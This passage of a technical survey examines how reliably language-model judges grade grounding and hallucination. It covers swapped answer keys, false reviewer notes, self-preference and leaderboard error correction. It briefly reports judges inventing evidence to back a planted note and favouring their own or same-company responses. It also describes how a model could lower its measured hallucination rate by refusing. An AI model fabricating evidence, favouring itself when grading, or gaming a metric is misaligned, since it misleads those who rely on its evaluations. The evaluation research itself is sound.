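(Accuracy should be the average of the last two columns. For the reasoning version of Qwen that average is 84.5, slightly below the published 85.2.)

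With swapped keys, a judge that marked everything incorrect would score 50%, and one that ignored the key and graded from its own knowledge would score zero. GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen-3-30B came close to marking everything incorrect. They correctly rejected most of the original answers, but also rejected most of the answers that matched the key. They seem to have accepted an answer only when the key and their own knowledge both supported it. Qwen-2.5-72B ignored the key more often, accepting 77% of the original answers even though the key contradicted them.

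GPT-5 made few errors, and most were also of this kind. It wrongly accepted 8.2% of the original answers and wrongly rejected 1.2% of the matching ones. If it graded supplied facts the same way, it would rarely flag a faithful response but would sometimes pass one that silently replaced the supplied fact with the true one.

### What makes a judge reject the key

Judges have more trouble with far-fetched keys than with believable ones. In another version of the test, GPT-5 wrote plausible wrong answers, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. GPT-4o's gap on the science questions fell from 48.7 points to 22.0, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 59.8 to 13.2. When the swapped key named a person, the gap was larger for famous people than for obscure ones. Larger models weren't reliably better. On general-knowledge questions with random swaps, the gap was 30.4 points for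 Qwen-2.5-32B and 23.7 for the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B.

Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to conflict with the judge's own knowledge. They took questions where the judge's answer differed from the key and used that answer as the swapped key. The gap almost disappeared, which suggests that judges can follow a swapped key when they agree with it.

The explanation is probably right, but this part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. On these questions, the judge disagrees with the original key and agrees with the swapped one. If disagreement alone caused errors, the judge should have done worse with the original keys, but it did about equally well with both. The judge may have been unsure of its answers, or they may have barely differed from the keys, as when GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the key had "separationism". A conflict seems to matter mainly when the judge has a firm belief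 or the key looks absurd.

Changing the instructions helped only a little. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o, with these accuracy gaps on the science questions, in points:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Base the verdict only on the key | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason step by step first | 66.2 | 17.8 |
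| Reason several times and take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction cut the gap for random swaps by about a third on average across the four datasets. Asking GPT-4o to reason first helped with plausible keys but hurt with random science keys, because it let the model dispute them. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o wrote that the key was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked "Bing Russell" incorrect. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one, and in all of them the model had overridden the key in this way.

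Models trained to reason did much better than GPT-4o did when it was prompted to reason. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that turning on a model's thinking mode also made it more resistant to several other biases, raising average scores from 83–91% to 91–94%.

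### From answer keys to supplied facts

A supplied fact can conflict with a judge's knowledge in the same way. Suppose a user is writing an alternative history in which the *Titanic* reached New York, and asks when the passengers disembarked. A response that gives the date in the user's notes is faithful, but a judge that behaves like GPT-4o might flag it because the ship sank. The Lindby example carries less of this risk because the harbour is invented, so no judge has learned anything that contradicts the crane fire.

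However, the study swapped answer keys, not source passages, and judges may treat the two differently. A key is a word or short phrase without context, so a grader who reads "Bing Russell" has good reason to suspect a mistake in the dataset. A passage can provide that context, as the notes for the *Titanic* story probably would by making it obvious that the voyage is fictional. But a passage is also longer, which makes it easier for the judge to miss the sentence that matters, so the error could be smaller or larger than with keys. Lee and colleagues don't claim that their result extends to summaries, fact checking or conversations. Researchers could test this by editing the fact in the passage, then having the judge grade one response that follows the edit and one that restores the truth.

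Sun and colleagues came closer to this in a small test. Models wrote free-text answers based on supplied passages, some of which contradicted what the models knew, and GPT-4o graded 50 of the answers. The average kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human annotators, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. If half the answers were correct, GPT-4o would have disagreed with an annotator on about five answers, and the annotators with each other on two or three, so the difference could easily be chance.

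In one of those disagreements, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the passage recommended sanding off the decay and applying motor oil. The expected answer was "yes". The response said home treatment works and repeated the passage's remedies, so it was faithful and matched the key. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This looks like the same failure Lee and colleagues found, though the danger may have affected the verdict as much as the falsehood did.

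### Whether stronger judges avoid the problem

Sun and colleagues argue that stronger models don't remove this risk and may increase it. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.2 lost accuracy when it was told to answer from its own knowledge and a passage contradicted that knowledge. But GPT-5.2 was answering questions there, not judging, and it relied too much on the passage, whereas GPT-4o relied too little on the supplied text when it was the judge. Their better evidence is that GPT-5.2 also sometimes relied on its memory when told to use only the passage.

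GPT-5, which served as a judge in the key-swapping study, had a gap of at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets. This is more direct evidence about judging, and it contradicts the idea that the problem grows with a model's strength. GPT-5 could still have trouble with passages, because working out what an implausible passage supports is harder than comparing a sentence with a short key. A developer using a model as strong as GPT-5 probably doesn't need to worry about unusual answer keys, but should still test the judge on passages that contradict common knowledge.

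### Events after the judge's training

A news assistant may report events that happened after the judge's training data was collected. No published experiment seems to compare how a judge treats supplied events from before and after that date.

The nearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' results on FreshQA, a dataset that sorts questions by how quickly their answers change. Judges had smaller accuracy gaps on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones, probably because weaker knowledge made them less likely to dispute the key. The questions came from an August 2025 version of the dataset, while the GPT-4o judge dated from August 2024. The judge's own answer differed from the original key on 200 of 452 questions, although some of those differences may be in wording. It still graded answers against the original keys with 97% to 98% accuracy, so it usually accepted a true answer that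 it wouldn't have given itself.

This is reassuring for events that are merely missing from the judge's training data. A recent event that overturns a fact well covered in that data is more likely to cause errors. If a prompt reports that a head of state who held office for decades has died, a response that names the successor is faithful but contradicts what the judge learned in training. A direct test would pair a news article about each recent event with one about a similar older event, and have the judge grade a faithful and a distorted response to each article. If the judge flagged more of the faithful responses about recent events as unfaithful, its outdated knowledge would be the likely cause.

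### Whether a correct answer makes a judge lenient

A judge that reads "No, a strike closed the harbour" may object less to the strike because "no" is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related bias, "fallacy oversight", in which a judge overlooks logical errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the result is correct. Measuring such leniency requires an experiment that keeps the misuse the same and changes only whether the answer is correct, and no published study appears to have done this.

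The Lindby case shows how such an experiment could work. Changing "No" to "Yes" in a response would also change how well its parts fit together, so it is better to leave the response alone and change the date in the question. The harbour was closed from 3 to 12 March, so "no" is correct for a ship arriving on 5 March and incorrect for one arriving on 15 March:

| Response | Ship arrives on 5 March | Ship arrives on 15 March |
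|---|---|---|
| "No, a strike closed the harbour from 3 to 12 March" | correct answer, wrong cause | incorrect answer, wrong cause |
| "No, the fire closed the harbour from 3 to 12 March" | correct answer, right cause | incorrect answer, right cause |

The judge would see the prompt, the question and one response, without the answer key, since the key could itself influence the verdict. Its only task would be to decide whether the response gives the cause stated in the prompt. A broader question about misuse would spoil the comparison, because applying the closure to 15 March is arguably a misapplication. The judge should flag the strike for both dates and the fire for neither. Its leniency towards correct answers is

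leniency = P(flags the strike | incorrect answer) − P(flags the strike | correct answer)

Interpreting this number requires the responses with the right cause. Suppose the judge flags the strike 90% of the time when the answer is incorrect and 70% when it is correct, a leniency of 20 points. If it also flags the fire 25% of the time when the answer is incorrect and 5% when it is correct, its balanced accuracy is 82.5% in both situations. The judge is stricter about both causes when the answer is incorrect, but equally good at telling them apart. If it instead flags the fire 5% of the time in both situations, a correct answer does make misuse harder for the judge to detect.

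Such an experiment would need many different facts. It would need about 290 responses in each group, or fewer if it compared matched pairs, to have an 80% chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 80% to 70%.

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) ran part of this experiment on mathematics. They took 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model replace one middle step with a version that didn't follow from the steps before it. The rest of each solution, including its ending, stayed the same. Three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, read the whole solution and had to find the first bad step. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, so a correct ending didn't make them overlook most faults. But the experiment had no altered solutions with wrong endings for comparison, and the judges also reported errors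 in many solutions that had none.

Kwon's judge models come closer to showing leniency. They passed notes that restated rumours as facts, reasoning that the notes kept the core fact. Keeping the core fact isn't the same as reaching a correct final answer, but in both cases a judge may excuse a distortion because the main point is right.

### Reasoning that changes the verdict on an answer

More evidence exists for the opposite influence, where the reasoning affects how a judge grades the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges without an answer key decide whether short answers were correct, first seeing only the answer and then also the reasoning that led to it.

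The small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of the general-knowledge questions correctly. When it judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning raised the share it accepted from 57.8% to 88.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer of the answers when it saw the reasoning (18.8%, down from 43.0%), and more of its verdicts were correct (84.0%, up from 75.8%), apparently because it found errors in the reasoning that the answers alone didn't reveal.

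When the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more wrong answers. The share accepted (calculated from the published figures) rose from about 17% to 87% for GPT-4o and from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge that does well with clumsy responses may therefore do much worse with fluent ones, even when the final answers are equally wrong.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the boiling point of water, into the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for Qwen3-8B's unchanged answers fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning and to 39.2% when they came at the end. Doubting an answer after odd reasoning is sensible, but a judge that reacted this way when checking the use of supplied facts could penalise a response for mentioning that Lindby is a ferry port. The judges in this study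 had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, and might have been harder to sway if they had been allowed to reason.

This effect also occurs when the judge sees an image. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion. The study separates shifts in a judge's strictness from changes in its ability to tell good answers from bad. The responses with the right cause would allow the same separation in the Lindby experiment.

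### A false note from an earlier reviewer

Some judges can run code, open files and query databases, so they can check a result instead of relying on a written account. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a single false sentence still overturned up to 40% of such judges' correct verdicts.

Four judge models decided whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database or fixing a software bug. Each judge examined each task three times, and the majority result was its normal verdict. It then repeated the process with an added note that a domain expert had supposedly already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The harmful flip rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the note was added. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely but still failed the agent because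 of the note.

Notes that asserted a fault had much more effect than notes that asked the judge to check for one, and confident notes had more effect than tentative ones. Even an offhand remark from someone who said they had only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

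Brown and colleagues used three models to classify what went wrong. For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of harmful flips were "over-trust", in which the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence to support the note. One of the classifying models was also a judge, so the exact shares are less certain than the flips themselves, which the researchers checked with programs.

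A warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced harmful flips for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced helpful flips, in which the note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. If a judge is normally right in 80 of 100 cases, the notes would spoil about 14 correct verdicts and repair six wrong ones, a net loss of eight. With the warning, they would spoil four and repair two or three, a net loss of about two. The warning is worthwhile here, where every note contradicted the judge. It would be less useful if the earlier reviewers were usually right, and a judge that gives some weight to an expert's opinion isn't unreasonable.

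These verdicts were about whether an agent had finished a task, not whether a response was faithful. But pipelines that check supplied facts often pass one judge's verdict to another, and a note such as "first check: no hallucination found" could have a similar effect. Giving the second judge only the prompt and the response avoids this. Even labels that make no claim about a response's quality can affect a judge. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured responses attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and both over those attributed to a language model.

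### Models that grade their own responses

Judge models sometimes grade responses that they wrote themselves. A high score for its own work doesn't prove that a judge is biased, because the work may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by comparing the judges' scores with human scores for the same responses. Leaving out some further adjustments, their model is

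judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ × (1 if the judge wrote the response, otherwise 0)

β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is the bonus it gives its own responses. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the constant is zero. If people give two responses 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.4 to the other.

Nine models wrote 5,364 responses and scored them on six qualities, including faithfulness to the input. Across all six, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. On faithfulness, Mistral Large stood out for overrating its own responses, and Llama 3 8B for marking its own down sharply. Self-preference therefore doesn't always make a model's hallucination rate look too low.

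The study's faithfulness results are less certain than the rest because human raters saw little difference between the models on faithfulness, which made their ratings a weak baseline. The models are also old. Still, the biases were large enough to matter in a close comparison. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02 points overall, roughly the size of the bonus. A developer comparing the two would do better with a judge from a third company, or with several judges from different companies.

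### Faults that aren't there

The solutions that Mittal and Arike left unaltered show how often judges report errors that don't exist. When the judges assessed a single step, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 11.4% of correct steps, o4-mini 10.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 29.6%. When they read whole solutions, they reported an error in 40% to 55% of the perfect ones:

| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Perfect solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
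|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 67.2% |

An increase is expected because a longer text offers more chances for a false alarm. A judge that treated each step independently, with a false-alarm rate of 11.4% per step, would flag about 79% of perfect solutions at the typical length here of 13 steps. The judges did better than that but still flagged far too many. When a solution did contain an error, they identified the right step only 56% to 68% of the time. A judge can therefore be right that a response is faulty but blame the wrong part of it, and a test that records only the overall verdict would count this as a success.

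Long steps seem especially prone to false alarms. According to *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini underestimated the share of correct reasoning steps by 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters and by about 30 points for longer ones. The largest gap was 44 points, for steps near the end that restated something. These steps often summarise the final answer, and the model may have penalised the repetition. A similar judge checking supplied facts could accept a date when it first appears in a response but object when the conclusion repeats it.

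A judge can also misdescribe what it has read. In some of the harmful flips that Brown and colleagues studied, the judge relied on evidence it had made up or on a requirement that wasn't part of the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies, warns that judges may hallucinate and may share weaknesses with the models they grade. For example, if both models tend to confuse two drugs with similar names, the judge is likely to miss that mistake.

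Some of these errors are easy to find if the judge has to quote the words at fault, as the contradiction judge in *HoT* does. A program can check whether the quoted words appear in the response and whether the words they supposedly contradict appear in the prompt. If the judge quotes "13 March" from a response that doesn't contain it, the program can discard the verdict. The program can't detect when a judge quotes both texts accurately but wrongly labels them a contradiction, such as "closed from 3 to 12 March" and "reopened on 12 March". A person would have to read the two quotations to notice that they agree.

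## Published hallucination rates and the error in them

Judges' mistakes carry over into any figure computed from their verdicts, including the hallucination rates and grounding scores on public leaderboards. Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard and one run by Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, both test how well models use a supplied document. The same model can look several times less reliable on one than on the other.

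### The two checks in FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 prompts. Each contains a document, a request about it, and an instruction to use nothing else. Contractors wrote the requests, and half the prompts stay private so that developers can't train on them (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. The contractors avoided requests that need mathematics or logical reasoning, so mistakes like the one in Lindby response 4, which compared two correct dates wrongly, should be rare.

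A response passes only if it meets the user's request and the document supports its claims. Without the first requirement, a model could score well with short, evasive answers. For example, if a user asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the model could reply that the company "faced challenges". The financial report would support that reply, but the user wouldn't learn why revenue fell.

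The first check has no answer key, but it still makes a score meant to measure grounding depend partly on the quality of the answer. A response that dodges the request counts the same as one that invents a figure, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that the model hallucinated in 30% of its responses. In version 1, the check lowered scores by only 1% to 5%, because a response failed it only if all three judge models rejected it. That was still enough to move Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

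The grounding check follows the strict rule, so one unsupported claim fails the whole response. Two of the three judges were told to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, and to use no world knowledge unless it was "truly trivial". They should fail a response that turns the Lindby fire into a strike, but also one that correctly adds that Lindby is a ferry port. A response that openly corrected a false document would probably fail too, because the benchmark requires models to leave out what they know even when it conflicts with the document. The score therefore combines misremembering, misapplication and harmless additions.

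Each judge's score for a model is the share of responses it passes, and the published score is the average across judges. Averaging limits the effect of favouritism, since Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own responses about 3% higher. The judges differed much more in strictness. Before any disqualifications, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69.2% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-preview to the public prompts, while GPT-4o passed 50.1% of them.

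### New judges for the same prompts

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced version 2, which keeps the same prompts but replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changes their instructions. The researchers compared candidate judges on 320 responses that people had labelled, 252 of them grounded and 68 not. They chose by macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores on grounded and ungrounded responses, so the rarer ungrounded responses count as much as the others. Plain accuracy would have favoured the old judge Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was right on 81% of the responses because it passed nearly all of them.

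The following counts can be worked out from the published precision and recall:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed, of 68 | Grounded responses flagged, of 252 | Share of all responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 58 | 3 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 48 | 29 | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 49 | 54 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 35 | 42 | 76.6% |
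| GPT-5 (version 2) | 22 | 69 | 64.1% |

The new judges catch many more ungrounded responses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still passes about half of them, and GPT-5 flags more than a quarter of the grounded ones. Their balanced accuracies are about 66% and 70%. The real figures may be a little lower, because the researchers picked the judges using these same responses.

Much of GPT-5's strictness comes from the "slightly" changed instructions. With the old instructions, it passed 49 of the 68 ungrounded responses and flagged 18 of the 252 grounded ones, so it would have given the whole set a score of 88.4% instead of 64.1%. In version 1, GPT-4o was also sensitive to its instructions. It passed 32% of ungrounded responses with the template that Jacovi and colleagues chose for it, and 98% with one modelled on another benchmark's grading instructions.

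The two papers have no models in common, so they don't directly show how much a model's score changed between versions, but we can estimate the change from the table. Version 1's judges would have given the same 320 responses an average score of 85.9%, and version 2's would give them 70.3%, nearly 16 points lower. The correct score according to the human labels is 78.8%, so on this sample version 1's judges scored about seven points too high and version 2's score about eight points too low.

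Second-hand figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this estimate. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects developers' own results, lists 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of the model, apparently on version 1. The released model scores 74.2% on version 2, 13.6 points lower. The preview and the released model may differ, but the drop mostly reflects the change of judges. None of the 13 scores on the LLM Stats page has been independently verified, and a reader comparing them needs to know which version each one belongs to.

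### Grounding and knowledge of the world

Version 2 is part of a suite that also tests factual knowledge. Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, in charge of the private prompts and the testing. In the part called Parametric, models answer questions from memory, without documents or a search engine. These are some of the scores from December 2025, in percent:

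| Model | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the scores still show why a developer should report misuse of supplied material separately from factual errors. o3 answered many more factual questions correctly than Claude 4.5 Opus but did far worse on grounding, the test of how well a model uses supplied documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual knowledge and five points lower on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first in the suite because the overall score averages these two parts with tests of web search and questions about images.

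Cheng and colleagues give each grounding score a margin of error, which is 2.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro. That is about what chance alone would produce with 1,719 prompts, so it doesn't seem to allow for the judges' mistakes. The error from those mistakes is much larger, and testing more prompts wouldn't reduce it.

### Vectara's two leaderboards

Vectara has published a leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023, using its own detector, HHEM. By 2025 the best models' scores had bunched together, and the company rebuilt the leaderboard with harder material. Vectara announced the new version shortly after Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025. The new version uses more than 7,700 private articles, up from 1,000, in fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Models must summarise each article in at most a fifth of its length, without drawing inferences or adding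 outside knowledge. HHEM scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, at 3.3%. Several of the strongest models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. One possible reason is that stronger models condense and connect more of the article, which leaves more room for error than staying close to the original wording. Another is that HHEM may flag sound inferences as hallucinations. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the announcement gives no false-positive or false-negative rate for HHEM on the new articles.

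Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate, whereas FACTS Grounding counts them as failures. Vectara reports the share of articles that a model did summarise separately, as the "answer rate". Its list of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, but a model can still lower its hallucination rate by refusing. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles. If it refuses 50 of those 100 and summarises everything else, its hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (50 of 950) and it still meets the 95% requirement.

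FaithJudge, which shows a judge model other labelled summaries of the same article, has a separate leaderboard and hasn't replaced HHEM on the main one. Using it there would require human-labelled summaries of more than 7,700 articles, which would be expensive. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Several models appear on more than one of the leaderboards. Vectara's announcement shows most HHEM rates only in charts, so the table includes just those that its text quotes:

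| Model | Failed FACTS Grounding, version 2 | Flagged by HHEM | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | not quoted | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | not quoted | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | not quoted | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 13.6% | not listed |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | over 10% | not listed |

Some of the difference comes from the tasks. FACTS Grounding asks for long responses, which have more chances to fail under the strict rule, and it also counts responses that don't meet the request as failures. But the judges' error rates could also account for much of the difference, so none of these columns can be taken as the share of responses that misuse a document.

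### Working back to the true rate

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. Let θ be the true hallucination rate, FN the judge's false-negative rate and FP its false-positive rate. The judge flags the hallucinated responses it catches and the clean ones it gets wrong, so the share of all responses that it flags is

q = θ × (1 − FN) + (1 − θ) × FP

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives q − FP = θ × (1 − FN − FP), and therefore

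θ = (q − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It applies to any judge that does better than guessing.

The correction matters most when hallucinations are rare. On RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol had a false-negative rate of 5.9% and a false-positive rate of 28.8%. If 5% of a model's responses really misuse a supplied fact, a judge with those error rates flags

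0.05 × 0.941 + 0.95 × 0.288 = 0.047 + 0.274 = 32.1%

of them. About 85% of its flags (0.274 of 0.321) are false alarms. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the flagged share rises only to 35.3%. A developer who saw those two figures a month apart might dismiss the change as noise, even though the problem had become twice as common.

pplx had the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, 82.7%, but a false-negative rate of 31.5% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Its raw figures look very different:

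| True rate | Flagged by a judge like gpt-6-sol | Flagged by a judge like pplx |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 32.1% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 35.3% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 41.9% | 16.3% |

The flagged share equals the true rate θ only when θ = FP / (FP + FN), where false alarms and misses cancel out. That value is about 9% for pplx and 83% for gpt-6-sol. A judge overestimates hallucination when the true rate is below that value and underestimates it when the true rate is above it.

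The formula also limits how far a low published rate can overstate the true one. HHEM flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so false alarms can't have inflated the figure by more than 3.3 percentage points. The true rate could still be higher than 3.3% if HHEM missed hallucinations. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean summaries and missed half of the hallucinated ones, the true rate would be 4.7%. If it missed 80% instead, the true rate would be about 12%.

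If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, its errors shrink the gaps between models but don't change their ranking, because the share of answers it flags still rises steadily with the true rate. With gpt-6-sol's error rates, a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as 6.5 points.

### Error rates that don't carry over

A judge's error rates vary between models and between datasets. Suppose two models each misuse a fact in 5% of their responses, but one writes longer responses, and the judge's false-positive rate is 30% on those and 20% on the shorter ones. With a false-negative rate of 5.9% for both, the judge flags 33.2% of the longer responses and 23.7% of the shorter ones. The model that writes more looks much worse, although the two are equally faithful. Correcting both scores with one average false-positive rate would widen the gap.

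Correcting FACTS Grounding's failure rates for judge error can give an impossible result. On the 320 labelled responses, the two new judges had an average false negative rate of 41.9% and an average false positive rate of 22.0%. If every failure is treated as a grounding failure, the formula changes Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate from 25.8% to 10.5%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 31.0% to 24.9%, and o3's from 63.8% to 116%. Judges that miss 41.9% of ungrounded responses can't flag more than 58.1% of a model's responses, even if every one is ungrounded, so o3's 63.8% is too high for these error rates. Either the judges make different errors on o3's responses, or many of those responses failed because they didn't meet the request. The corrected Gemini figures look plausible and would widen the gap between the two models from five points to 14, but they could be wrong for the same reasons.

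Even where the error rates apply, small mistakes in measuring them can noticeably change the estimated true rate. Suppose a judge flags 32.1% of responses, and a developer estimates a true rate of 5% using the false-positive rate of 28.8%. If the real false-positive rate were 26%, the true rate would be 8.9%, and if it were 31%, the true rate would be 1.7%. The RAGTruth test set has 1,732 responses without a marked fault, which is a large sample for this field, but gpt-6-sol's false-positive rate still has a margin of error of about two points either way. That gives an estimate of 5% a margin of about three points either way.

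Second, some of the "false alarms" are probably real faults. Reviewers later found faults in 676 of the RAGTruth responses that the first annotators had passed. If half of gpt-6-sol's roughly 500 false alarms were among those 676, its false-positive rate by the newer labels would be about 24%. Its false-negative rate would be about 30%, because it would have missed the rest of the newly found faults. A flagged share of 32.1% would then correspond to a true rate of 18% rather than 5%.

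The newer labels seem to follow a stricter standard, so the two estimates partly measure different things, and neither is simply right. A developer who publishes a corrected rate should also publish the annotation rules behind the correction. Someone who cares only about changed dates and causes would need error rates for those faults, which RAGTruth's overall figures don't include.

### Estimating the rate from a few human labels

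The safest way to learn a judge's error rates is to have people label a random sample of the responses in question. Such samples are usually small, so they give only rough error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood estimation for this situation. The method uses the human labels to set bounds on the judge's error rates, then finds the true rate that best fits all the data while keeping the error rates within those bounds.

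Suppose a developer has a judge's verdicts on 10,000 responses, 3,210 of them flagged. People have also labelled a further 200 random responses, which the judge graded too:

| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, according to people | 9 | 1 |
| Clean, according to people | 55 | 135 |

The method first bounds each error rate with the range that has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels and no other information. The range for the false-positive rate, based on the 190 clean responses, is about 25% to 33%. The range for the false-negative rate is much wider, about 6% to 29%, because it is based on only 10 hallucinated responses.

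These bounds alone don't settle much. Putting their extremes into the correction formula gives true rates from zero to about 15%. The method therefore also considers how probable the observed counts would be under each combination of θ, FN and FP. A response that is hallucinated and flagged, for instance, has probability θ × (1 − FN). For the 10,000 responses without human labels, only the total share flagged, q, matters. The logarithm of the probability of all the counts together is

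9 log[θ(1 − FN)] + 1 log[θ × FN] + 55 log[(1 − θ)FP] + 135 log[(1 − θ)(1 − FP)] + 3,210 log q + 6,790 log(1 − q)

A computer searches for the combination that makes this sum largest while keeping both error rates within their bounds. In this example the two sets of data agree well, and the answer is close to 5%.

The bounds help most when there are few human labels or the two sets of data disagree. Without them, the search can fit an odd flagged share by choosing an implausible error rate. The bounds add some bias whenever they exclude the true value, which 75% ranges will often do. Shen and colleagues show that the harm from a fixed mistake in the assumed error rates persists as labels accumulate, while the benefit of assuming them shrinks. With many human labels, an unconstrained search is better. Their own bounds tighten as labels are added, which should reduce this problem, but their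 proofs cover only fixed values, not bounds that come from the same labels as the estimate.

The method was tested on toxic comments and unsafe responses, not on hallucinations. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimated and true rates) by up to about 9% compared with other ways of combining human and judge labels. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. These gains are useful but modest, since a 9% cut in squared error makes the typical error less than 5% smaller.

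Their analysis also implies that, for a developer measuring a rare fault, errors in the judge's false-positive rate matter far more than errors in its false-negative rate. The effects of small errors in the two are in the ratio (1 − θ) to θ, where θ is the true rate of the fault. At a true rate of 5%, overestimating the false-positive rate by one point shifts the result 19 times as much as the same mistake in the false-negative rate. A random sample therefore works well, because most of it will be clean responses, which are the ones used to estimate the false-positive rate. A sample chosen for a balanced mix of judge scores is good for finding out what a judge misses, but it would distort the estimate unless the developer weighted each score group by its share of all responses.

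The other concerns the choice of judge. When judge verdicts are plentiful and the method has no bounds, they reduce the variance of an estimate from human labels alone by a fraction

ρ² = (1 − FN − FP)² × θ(1 − θ) / [q(1 − q)]

which is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. At a true rate of 5%, this comes to 9% for a judge with gpt-6-sol's error rates and 33% for one with pplx's. Any number of verdicts from the first judge would make 200 human labels worth about 220, while verdicts from the second would make them worth about 300. The two have the same balanced accuracy, but the judge with fewer false alarms is much more useful for measuring how often a rare fault occurs.

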